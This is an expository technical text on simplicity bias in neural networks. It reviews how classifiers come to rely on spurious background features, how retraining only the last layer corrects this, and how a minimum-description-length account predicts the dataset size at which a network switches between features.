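A neural network can combine features in more complicated ways than the classifier in the example, so one might expect a large network to use everything that predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial tasks to test this. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. One number was a simple feature, with positive values for one class and negative values for the other. Each of the other 49 was a complex feature, in which the two classes occupied five alternating bands along the number line. Separating the classes takes one cut-off for the simple feature and four for a complex one. The researchers define simplicity by this count, or more exactly by the smallest number of linear pieces that a classifier needs to make the best use of a feature. (Description length, the subject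 of the next section, measures it in bits.)

Each feature alone could predict the label perfectly. To find out which ones a trained network used, Shah and colleagues randomised features by giving each example values drawn from other examples, which removed any connection between those values and the label. Randomising the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while randomising all 49 complex features had no effect on their predictions. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Yet when the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

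In another version, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while the complex features, now with seven bands, always did. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored 94–95% on new examples. They labelled 98.4–99.9% of the training examples correctly, which suggests that they memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the complex features. An extensive search over training settings did not improve their test accuracy.

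The same paper proves a result of this kind for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one simple feature, one three-band feature and noise. The weights on the simple feature grow to roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times those on the banded feature, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and the weights on the banded feature hardly move from their random starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias more rigorously for networks of this depth, and notes that earlier demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic data, where it is easier to say what counts as a feature.

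Shah and colleagues also tried images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. One network reached 95.4% accuracy using the vehicle alone, but four standard architectures trained on the combined images relied entirely on the digit. Since the digit always matched the vehicle, the networks could classify the training images correctly without learning anything else. Waterbirds is less extreme, because 240 of its training images contradict the background rule.

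### Predictive features and available features

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They varied the two independently. For each example, they drew two random numbers, a core feature whose sign matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was at most as reliable. They encoded both in a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its part of the encoding by a larger factor than the core feature's.

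Even the statistically optimal classifier should make some use of the shortcut here, because neither feature predicts the label perfectly. The researchers therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the optimal classifier did. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available than the core feature, networks relied more on the shortcut even if it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks.

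Linear models showed little of this bias, while networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units did show it. That is compatible with the worked example, where the linear classifier's preference for the background is temporary as long as some images contradict it. For a very wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer, the paper derives a simple rule. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

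$$a_i\,\mu_i, \qquad \rho_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\mu_i/\sqrt{2}\right)\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's availability, $\rho_i$ is the proportion of examples on which its sign gives the right label, and $\mu_i$ is a number that rises with $\rho_i$. The function erf is the standard error function from statistics. For a core feature that is right 90% of the time $\mu$ is 1.28, and for a shortcut that is right 85% of the time it is 1.04. The rule therefore favours the shortcut once it is about 1.24 times as available. It gives only the direction of the preference, and its derivation uses several approximations. To study the bias at these same predictivities, the researchers made the shortcut 64 times as available.

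Backgrounds should be easy for a network to detect. A background usually covers more of the picture than the object does. Its texture repeats, so a small filter that responds to ripples in water can detect them in many places, whereas recognising a bird's shape requires relating parts that vary in position and pose. Large areas of background also often share a colour, which a network can detect without working out any shape.

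Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of area with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle was larger, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) relied on its colour too much, even when it was the less reliable clue. In Waterbirds, with the bird's reliability fixed at 99%, a stronger link between background and label lowered accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted, much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on those images.

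This does not mean that networks always find scenery easier than objects. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature. The table compares the reversed task with the ordinary one, using networks pretrained on ImageNet for both.

| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst group, naming the bird | Worst group, naming the background |
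|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 36.1% |

A misleading background harms a network that has to name the bird almost as much as a misleading bird harms one that has to name the background. If the background were much easier to extract than the bird, a misleading bird should do little harm. ImageNet contains many photographs of birds, so pretraining has probably made birds easy to extract too. How easily a network can extract a feature thus seems to depend on both the image and what the network has already learned.

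### How early the groups separate

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse the first steps of training in a network with one hidden layer. They treat each image as the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ and noise. At the start of training such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and after $t$ steps the two features contribute to its output approximately in proportion to

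$$\text{core: } t\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad \text{spurious: } t\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $n_c$ is the number in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of images with the spurious feature in class $c$ and in the other class $c'$. The lengths $\lVert v_c\rVert$ and $\lVert v_s\rVert$ measure how strong each feature is in the input.

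The Waterbirds counts show how these formulas work, although real photographs do not meet their assumptions. The training set has 1,113 waterbirds. Water appears behind 1,057 of them and behind 184 landbirds, a difference of 873. If both features were equally strong, the bird would contribute more. Water contributes more only if its squared strength is more than 1,113/873, or about 1.3, times that of the bird.

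If the network does learn the background first, its output for a waterbird on water moves quickly towards the correct label, while its output for a waterbird on land lags behind or moves the wrong way. Clustering the outputs within each class should then separate the majority group from the minority group after a few passes through the data, without background labels. Yang and colleagues observed this with coloured digits, where colour almost entirely determined a small network's output up to the second pass. Their training method, SPARE, forms such clusters and then samples images from the smaller ones more often. They report worst-group accuracy up to 21.1% higher than earlier methods.

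Their analysis also covers a slightly later stage, once the nearly linear phase has converged. It compares the two features' noise-to-signal ratios, which measure how much each feature varies relative to its strength. For majority images, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the ratios for the spurious and core features. If the background's ratio were a tenth of the bird's, the bird could contribute only about 0.14 to an output whose target is +1 or −1. This bound applies to one point early in training, so the model could still learn the bird later.

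Groups may also separate less neatly. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. One rule (the core feature) defined the label, and a simpler rule (the spurious feature) agreed with it most of the time. Some rules were parities, which multiply a set number of entries together and become much harder to learn as that number grows. Others were "staircases", in which learning the easy parts helps with the harder parts. With staircases, the networks learned the core and spurious features at the same time. Methods that rely on the network learning the spurious feature first can fail completely here.

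In the same experiments, simpler spurious rules and stronger correlations slowed the learning of the core rule. The effect of correlation was small up to a threshold and then rose sharply. But even when the spurious rule agreed with the label 99% of the time, the networks eventually learned the core rule perfectly. They trained on an unlimited supply of new examples, so they could not succeed by memorising the exceptions. On datasets of limited size, the delay worsened final performance.

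### Retraining only the last layer

As the tests on grey backgrounds suggested, a network can learn the bird and still follow the background. One possible reason is that its last layer, which adds up weighted features to score each class, gives the bird's features too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this possibility with a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, skewed training set.
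2. Remove the last layer and keep everything before it fixed.
3. Pass a small set of images through the fixed layers and record the features. Every group must have the same number of images in this set.
4. Train a new last layer on those features by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier.

For Waterbirds, they used about 500 held-out images to fit weights for 2,048 features. With so few images, logistic regression could easily overfit, so they added a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They also fitted the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

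Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped as much on the common groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the group where the loss is highest. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% and needs group labels for all the training images.

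The training settings affected the original last layer much more than the features. Across eight combinations of settings, the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. After DFR retrained the last layer, it ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%. The network that had scored 24.1% reached 88.0%, so most of its failure came from how its original last layer weighted the features it had already learned.

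Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to ImageNet-9, using features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Their baseline, a new last layer trained on the original photographs, scored 92% on objects against a black background and 86% on Mixed-Rand. They then trained other last layers on Mixed-Rand images, alone or combined with the originals.

| Images used for the last layer | Answers unchanged by a new background | Mixed-Rand answers that name the background's class |
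|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 14.8% |
| Mixed-Rand | 92.4% | 11.2% |
| Original and Mixed-Rand | 93.1% | 11.7% |

The last column is hard to interpret. The paper describes it as counting only answers that match the background and not the object, but 14.8% is slightly more than the 14% of Mixed-Rand images that the baseline got wrong. The count may include images whose random background came from the object's own class, which would be about one in nine images. If so, very little reliance on the background's class would remain after DFR. The new layers were also trained on pasted objects, which may account for some of the improvement. DFR helped only a little on a set of artistic renderings and other unusual depictions of objects, where the background is not the main difficulty.

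Qiu and colleagues examined why retraining the last layer works. In their networks, some neurons specialised in the core feature and others in the spurious one. The spurious neurons remained even after the network had learned the core feature well. Retraining helped mainly by reducing the weights on those neurons.

Like other forms of reweighting, DFR cannot help when a pairing of object and background is missing from all the available data.

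### Where the object features come from

On Waterbirds, much of the credit for DFR's success belongs to pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with features from different sources:

| Training of the feature layers | Worst group before DFR | Worst group after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds without minority groups | 31.9% | 89.9% |
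| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds only | 6.9% | 53.9% |

Features from ImageNet alone gave 88.7%, so most of what the last layer needed was there before the network saw any Waterbirds images. Without pretraining, DFR raised worst-group accuracy only to 53.9%, little better than guessing between two kinds of bird. The 4,795 training images appear to be too few for learning good bird features from scratch. The row without minority groups is also less surprising in this light, because pretraining had already supplied useful features. (For that row, the researchers used minority images from the training set to fit the last layer.)

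Networks can learn core features from skewed data without pretraining in other cases. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature, DFR raised the worst-group accuracy of a network trained from scratch from 39.8% to 85.0%. For a small network trained from scratch on coloured digits, the benefit depended on how often the colour matched the label:

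| Training images with the usual colour | Worst group before DFR | Worst group after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained with no link between colour and digit scored 94.5%. So when colour and digit were 95% correlated in training, the network still learned the digits almost as well as it could, though it often answered according to the colour. When almost no training images broke the link, the features it learned were worse.

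*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tests whether special training methods produce better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. After DFR, which retrains the last layer, ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six datasets, including chest X-rays and satellite images, no special method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had retrained last layers. The advantage of these methods therefore came largely from better weighting of features in the last layer.

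The choice of network and its pretraining made a much larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds using only ERM and DFR when they replaced a ResNet-50 with a pretrained ConvNeXt. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, did not improve the features much on most of the datasets.

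The evidence for hidden core features is weakest when the spurious feature always matches the label, as in the composite images with a digit on top. A probe could identify two of the three kinds of lower picture, but Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on the digits alone and fitted a new last layer to classify the lower pictures. These networks reached 92.1% accuracy on coats and dresses, about as well as the networks trained on the full images, so general-purpose features learned from digits could explain the probe's success on those pictures. Training on the full images clearly helped only when the lower picture was also a digit, where it raised accuracy from 92.5% to 99%.

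Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, found a similar limit in a four-class task that paired each photograph with a digit. One digit always appeared with cars or cats and the other with trucks or dogs, so the digit narrowed the answer to two classes and the network needed the photograph to choose between them. When Du paired dogs with the digit previously used for cars and cats, the network classified 99% of them as cats. It could still tell animals from vehicles in 96.8% of the test images, but it named the right class in only 49.2%. Retraining the last layer raised this to 68.1%, well short of the 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The network had learned the distinctions it couldn't get from the digit, such as car or cat, but not enough about those it could, such as cat or dog. The many-to-many tasks in Spawrious have the same structure, with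 backgrounds in place of digits.

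## Minimum description length and the choice between object and background

Gradient-based accounts of simplicity bias explain why a network picks up the background early in training, but they are less informative about how many images a fully trained network needs before it relies mainly on the bird. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, offers a way to estimate that number. Under this principle, which comes from the theory of data compression, the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest exact description of the data, including the bits needed to describe the model.

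In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to spurious features. They assume that a trained network learns the rule that gives the shortest total description of its training labels, and work out how that rule changes as the dataset grows.

### Bits for the model and bits for the labels

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same photographs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If there are two equally common labels, she can send one bit per photograph. A rule that predicts the labels may let her send fewer. In a two-part code, she first sends the rule and then whatever else Bob needs to recover every label exactly.

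If the rule gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with a probability of 0.95 takes only 0.07 bits, while one with a probability of 0.05 takes 4.32. (Fractions of a bit make sense because Alice encodes many labels together.) The total length is

$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to state the rule and $N$ is the number of images. The second part is the ordinary classification loss, measured in bits. ERM explicitly minimises only this part, so if networks behave like two-part compressors, their preference for short rules must come from the architecture and the training procedure.

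For a typical dataset of $N$ images, the expected length is

$$L(p) + N\,\ell(p)$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the rule's average loss per label. The rule takes the same number of bits however many images there are, while the bits for the labels grow in proportion to $N$. Some of the loss per label is unavoidable, because even the best possible rule may leave some uncertainty about the label. That amount is the same for every rule and doesn't affect which one is cheapest.

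Now compare a background rule, which is short but less accurate, with an object rule, which is longer but more accurate. Their total lengths are equal when

$$N^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{object}} - L_{\text{background}}}{\ell_{\text{background}} - \ell_{\text{object}}}$$

The background rule gives the shorter description when there are fewer than $N^{*}$ images, and the object rule does when there are more. Doubling the difference in rule length doubles $N^{*}$, and doubling the difference in loss per label halves it.

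### An invented example

The rule lengths and the last rule's loss in this example are invented. The other two losses follow from how often each rule is right.

| Rule | Bits to state the rule | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Background, right on 95% of images | 100 | 0.286 |
| Object, right on 99% of images | 1,000 | 0.081 |
| Object and environment | 10,000 | 0.02 |

The background rule's loss is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits per label. The last rule uses both the object and clues about where the photograph was taken. With camera traps, for instance, a classifier could recognise each location from its scenery and favour the animals common there. This helps at familiar locations but can mislead at new ones, and the rule takes many bits because it has to describe every location.

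These are the total lengths in bits:

| Images | Background | Object | Object and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 386 | 1,081 | 10,020 |
| 10,000 | 2,960 | 1,810 | 10,200 |
| 100,000 | 28,700 | 9,100 | 12,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 286,100 | 82,000 | 30,000 |

The object rule gives a shorter total description than the background rule above 900 / (0.286 − 0.081), or about 4,400 images. The rule that also uses the environment gives the shortest description above about 148,000 images. An MDL learner would therefore rely on the object alone only between those two sizes.

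More varied photographs can move the first crossing to a smaller number of images. If they reduce the background's reliability from 95% to 80%, the background rule's loss rises to 0.722 bits per label, and the object rule starts to give the shorter total description at about 1,400 images. With 2,000 images, the shorter description would then use the object, whereas with the same number of original images it would use the background.

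If the background matches the label in every training image, the background rule needs no extra bits to encode the labels. Adding more images of the same kind therefore can't make the object rule give the shorter total description. When both rules are always right, the rule that is shorter to describe gives the shorter total at every training set size. This is consistent with the difficulty classifiers have when a pairing is missing from training, as when the training set has no waterbirds on land.

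A large network can also memorise the images that contradict the background rule, but this saves almost nothing in a two-part code. Waterbirds has 240 such images among its 4,795, and specifying which ones they are takes about 1,400 bits, roughly the number needed to encode the background rule's errors. Memorising every label takes one bit per image if the labels are equally common, which gives the shortest code in the example when there are fewer than about 140 images. Marty and colleagues accordingly describe memorisation as the rational solution when there are too few data to justify a structured rule.

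The object rule does not always give the shortest total description at some dataset size. If the rule using object and environment took 1,200 bits to describe instead of 10,000, it would give a shorter total than the background rule from about 4,100 images, fewer than the object rule would need to do the same.

### Measuring a rule's length by how quickly a network learns it

It is hard to measure how many bits a network's rule for recognising birds takes. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the rule, but there is no general way to compute it. Writing out the network's parameters can take far more bits than sending the training labels directly. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that a million parameters at 32 bits each take 32 million bits. Sending all the labels of CIFAR-10, a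 set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, takes 166,000 bits without any model. Even methods designed to compress trained networks left them at more than 14 million bits.

Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") avoids sending the parameters:

1. Alice and Bob agree on an untrained network and an exact training procedure, including the random numbers it uses.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first few images without the help of a trained model.
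3. Each of them trains a copy of the network on the labels that Bob now has. The copies are identical.
4. Alice uses the network's predicted probabilities to encode the next block of labels, and Bob uses the same probabilities to decode them.
5. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label. He can then train the final network himself.

The total length is the sum of the losses on labels that the network had not yet seen:

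$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the network trained on the images before image $i$. With this code, Blier and Ollivier compressed the CIFAR-10 labels to 45,300 bits using a network with 93.3% test accuracy. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they compressed the labels from 199,000 bits to 4,100. They concluded that having many parameters does not prevent compression.

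A network can memorise random labels and reach 100% accuracy on its training images, but no code can be expected to compress them, because earlier labels do not help predict later ones. In prequential coding, each new random label therefore takes about as many bits to encode as it would without a model. The same is true of unpredictable exceptions to a background rule, so a network's ability to memorise them afterwards does not shorten the code.

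To estimate the length of the model alone, Marty and colleagues subtract the loss that the final network $p_N$ would have on the same labels:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

On a graph of loss against the number of training images, this is the area between the learning curve and its final level. The area is small for a rule that a network learns from a few images and large for one that takes thousands. If the loss fell in a straight line from 1 bit per label to its final value, the invented background rule of 100 bits would take about 280 images to learn, and the object rule of 1,000 bits about 2,200.

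This makes "simple" mean "quick for this network to learn". Researchers had already used a similar measure to compare learning biases. *What they do when in doubt* (2020), a study of networks that turn one sequence into another, used description length to compare two candidate rules directly. It recommended description length because the measure captures both how fast a learner finds a regularity and how the learner generalises, and suggested that the measure could work for images too.

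### A test with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on images of handwritten digits, 32 pixels on each side. The network had to decide whether a digit was at least 5. Each image belonged to one of two environments and could contain three features:

- The shape of the digit determined the label, except that the researchers could flip a chosen proportion of labels to make the shape less reliable.
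- The digit's colour depended on both label and environment. In one environment, low digits were green and high ones red, and in the other the colours were reversed.
- A watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right-hand edge, identified the environment. Each environment had its own bank of random patterns, so using the watermark required learning which patterns belonged to which environment.

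The colour alone is useful only if one environment is more common than the other. The watermark alone reveals nothing about the label, but once a network uses it to identify the environment, the colour determines the label exactly. The researchers could control how reliable and how complex these features were by changing the balance of environments, the proportion of flipped labels and the size of the watermark banks.

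Their first scenario had no useful watermark and no flipped labels. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, so the colour matched the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always matched it. As is usual with a spurious background, the easy clue was the less accurate one. The theory predicts that the network relies on colour when it has few images and on shape when it has many.

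The second scenario had equal numbers of images from the two environments, which made the colour useless on its own. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network using only the shape could be right at most 85% of the time. Each environment had 50 watermark patterns. The theory predicts that the network relies on shape at intermediate sizes and on the watermark at larger ones, because learning all 100 patterns takes many bits but allows more accurate predictions.

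To predict the dataset size at which each change should happen, the researchers trained networks on versions of the data with every feature except one shuffled. They used the learning curves to calculate the length of a rule based on that feature, then measured the rule's loss per label on test images from the original data. For each dataset size, they added the rule's length to its loss over all the labels. They also included partly learned rules, such as one that distinguishes digits by a few rough strokes, because these take fewer bits than fully learned rules and may have the lowest total when data are scarce. They predicted that at each size the network would use the feature whose rule had the lowest total.

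Separately, they trained new networks on the ordinary data, in which all the features were present. They averaged ten runs for dataset sizes up to 500 images and three runs for larger sizes. To find out which feature a network used, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. The observed switch was the dataset size at which shuffling the new feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

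In both scenarios, the networks changed features at about the predicted size. The predicted change was abrupt because each candidate rule used only one kind of feature, but the networks changed gradually and used a mixture for a while. In the second scenario, their reliance on the digit's shape rose until intermediate sizes, then fell as they began to use the watermark.

The researchers then varied the features:

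| Change to the data | Effect on the switch |
|---|---|
| Colour predicts the label less reliably | Earlier switch from colour to shape |
| Shape predicts the label less reliably | Earlier switch from shape to watermark |
| More watermark patterns to learn | Later switch from shape to watermark |

(One caption in the paper states the opposite for the number of patterns, but according to both the text and the theory, the switch comes later.) Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The points also lie close to the line where the two are equal, which the correlation alone would not show, since it could be just as high if every prediction were wrong by the same factor.

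Marty and colleagues derive two bounds on dataset size from these scenarios. Below the lower bound, the network relies on a simple spurious feature, and above the upper bound, it relies on complex features of the particular environments. In the invented example, the bounds are 4,400 and 148,000 images. The upper bound is more surprising because it implies that collecting more data from the same environments can make a classifier worse in a new one. Limiting the data would then act as a kind of regularisation.

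That is hard to turn into advice. The second scenario was designed so that the watermark and colour together predict the label perfectly, while the digit's shape predicts it with at most 85% accuracy. If the object were nearly always enough to identify the animal, using the environment would give a much smaller advantage, which would raise the upper bound. Estimating the bound for real photographs would also require isolating the environmental clues, as the researchers did by shuffling watermarks.

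### Evidence for a built-in preference for short rules

Marty and colleagues assume that networks behave like compressors. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for this assumption in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They measured a rule's complexity by compressing the list of its outputs, so this measure doesn't depend on how quickly a network learns the rule.

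The main experiment used inputs of seven digits, each 0 or 1. There are 128 such inputs, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^{128}$ possible rules. When a network learns from 64 of the inputs, $2^{64}$ rules fit the training data perfectly and differ only on the other 64. Choosing among these rules at random predicts those 64 no better than guessing. Trained networks do much better when the true rule is simple, so something other than the training data must favour simple rules.

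The researchers gave an untrained network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. The probability of a given rule fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the rule's complexity in bits. The number of rules with complexity $K$ grows as $2^{K}$, so the two effects nearly cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple rule as a complex one.

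This connects directly to two-part coding. According to Bayes' rule, the probability of a rule $f$ after seeing training data $S$ is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that rule. If the prior is $2^{-K(f)}$, the most probable rule is the one that minimises

$$K(f) - \log_2 P(S \mid f)$$

which has the same form as the bits for the model plus the bits for the labels. Training by gradient descent is not the same as Bayesian updating, but Mingard and colleagues found that their Bayesian calculation predicted the main pattern in the complexity of the rules that trained networks learned.

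The calculation also shows how more data can overcome the preference for simple rules. A rule that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of fitting 10 random training examples, but a 0.6% chance of fitting 100. As the training set grew, the rules the networks learned clustered around the true rule's complexity.

The researchers weakened the preference by starting some networks with more widely spread parameters. Those networks generalised much worse when the true rule was simple, and neither kind of network did well when the rule was very complex. The wider spread also raised error rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although these datasets were too large for the full calculation.

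These experiments support the idea that networks favour rules with short descriptions, but none had a spurious feature or a change of environment, so they provide no evidence about when a network switches from relying on the background to relying on the object. It is suggestive, though, that with the usual strong preference for simplicity, the rule networks most often learned was simpler than the true one.

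### Objections to the measure

Every bit that Alice sends encodes a label, so subtracting the final network's loss from the prequential length does not literally give the model's length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the method "not rigorous" and recommends it only for crude estimates. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) notes that the difference approximates the model's complexity only when prequential coding compresses the data and the model well together.

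In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave the method a firmer theoretical basis. They proved that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper bound on a form of the model's description length. By this measure, a trained network has a short description if the same training procedure would often produce it from the same images with other plausible labels. The proof also requires a condition that fails when a network fits its training data badly or memorises it so strongly that the parameters nearly identify the labels. There is no direct way to check this condition for realistic networks.

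They also tested whether the difference predicts the gap between performance on training images and on new images of the same kind. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was about 0.92, and it was similarly strong across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. For three of the CIFAR-100 networks, the difference was negative, which a length can't be. All three were severely underfitted, with less than 25% accuracy on their training images. The test images had the same mix of backgrounds as the training images, so these results don't show that shorter models do better when the background changes.

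An upper bound may also be far from the true length, and the predicted switch depends on the difference between two such bounds. If the method overestimates the length of the object rule by more than that of the background rule, the predicted switch comes too late. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), a study of language models, shows an error in the other direction. Features from networks with random parameters generally gave the shortest model lengths, because the classifiers trained on them could barely learn the task. A short length can therefore mean that the network has learned very little. Marty and colleagues try to avoid this by using enough images for each single-feature network to converge.

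The result also depends on the learner. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes prequential length as the information in a dataset relative to a particular learning algorithm. Blier and Ollivier got different lengths from the same type of network when they changed its training procedure. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) reported much shorter lengths for several image datasets after changing how the networks learned from each new batch.

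Large networks can also predict the first few blocks badly and then need many more examples to offset the extra code length. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks began to predict new CIFAR-10 labels better than guessing after 1,000 images, but its total code length stayed above that of a code with no model until 5,000. They could reduce this lag by switching between models during coding. The measured length of an object rule therefore includes any inefficiency in the network's learning from small datasets. This is reasonable for predicting what that network will do, but it makes the length a poor measure of the rule itself.

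This reasoning is also somewhat circular. If a simple feature is defined as one that a network learns quickly, it is unsurprising that the network uses it when data are scarce. The more informative result is that, across many settings, learning curves for separate features predicted when a network would switch between those features in combined data.

### Objections to the account

Real photographs violate the assumption that each candidate rule uses its own feature. The last-layer retraining by Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a network can learn features of the bird and still classify by the background. A theory in which the network has one rule at a time doesn't describe this well. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that when several features are partly reliable, the best compressor may combine them without any single one ever dominating.

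Earlier experiments give the theory mixed support. With unlimited new examples, the networks that Qiu and colleagues trained eventually learned the core rule. The theory predicts this because the total description length of the errors grows with the number of examples. But the networks that Shah and colleagues trained never switched from the simple feature to the more reliable complex ones. The theory can explain this if the complex features needed more data than the networks had. However, without separate estimates of the features' description lengths, the same explanation could fit almost any failure to switch.

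The coloured-digit task made such estimates possible because it was small and artificial. Each point on a learning curve required training a network to convergence, so the researchers used one small type of network and very simple images. Tests of dataset size on natural photographs can show whether reliance on backgrounds falls as data grow, but they usually lack the separate learning curves needed to predict the dataset size at which it should fall.

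Another objection is to the preference for short rules itself. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem as hard as vision is probably a shortcut, and that researchers should distrust it even when it does well on held-out data. It proposes training a deliberately limited network to detect shortcuts. This is compatible with Marty and colleagues' explanation of why networks use backgrounds. Both papers treat simplicity as an unreliable guide to what will work in a new environment. The formula for total length gives no reason to think simplicity is a reliable guide, since it counts only the bits needed for labels from the training distribution.

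### Pretraining and parameter count

The account suggests why pretraining helps. A network that has already learned to recognise feathers and bills needs fewer bird photographs to learn the object rule, so the rule is shorter for it. If pretraining cut the object rule in the invented example from 1,000 bits to 200 while the background rule stayed at 100, the switch would come at about 490 images instead of 4,400. This would fit the large advantage of pretrained features on Waterbirds.

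But pretraining may shorten other rules too. If it also shortened the rule using object and environment from 10,000 bits to 2,000, the upper bound would fall from 148,000 images to about 30,000. If it shortened only the background rule, the switch to the object would come later. The effect therefore depends on which features pretraining made easy to learn. Marty and colleagues propose this explanation of pretraining but didn't test it.

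The nearest evidence comes from language models. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why models rely on weak clues when they have also learned better ones. They found that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it appears in the later training data. These two factors play much the same roles as the two parts of the description length. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same approach to GPT-2. In its sentiment tasks, the spurious feature's description length ranged from about a fifth to more than five times that of the intended feature, so a spurious feature is not always the simpler one.

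These calculations assume that Alice and Bob already share the pretrained parameters. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) points out that a complete code would also have to describe the learner, including its starting parameters, and that this matters when comparing very different kinds of learner. A complete code might therefore be longer for a pretrained network than for an untrained one. The length measured from the network's actual starting parameters is still the relevant one for predicting which feature it will use.

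The theory has much less to say about the number of parameters. The equation for the switch contains the lengths of the rules and their losses, but no term for the size of the network. An older formula does include one. Under strong assumptions, stating a model with $d$ parameters takes about

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2 N$$

bits. Marty and colleagues' network had about 850,000 parameters. With 10,000 images, the formula would give more than 5 million bits, when simply listing the two-class labels takes at most 10,000. Blier and Ollivier note that deep networks don't usually satisfy the formula's assumptions, and their compression results are far below what it would predict.

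Mingard and colleagues found that calculations for infinitely wide networks agreed closely with results from their much smaller networks. They concluded that size isn't an important factor in why overparameterised networks generalise at all, but said it may affect how well a particular network performs.

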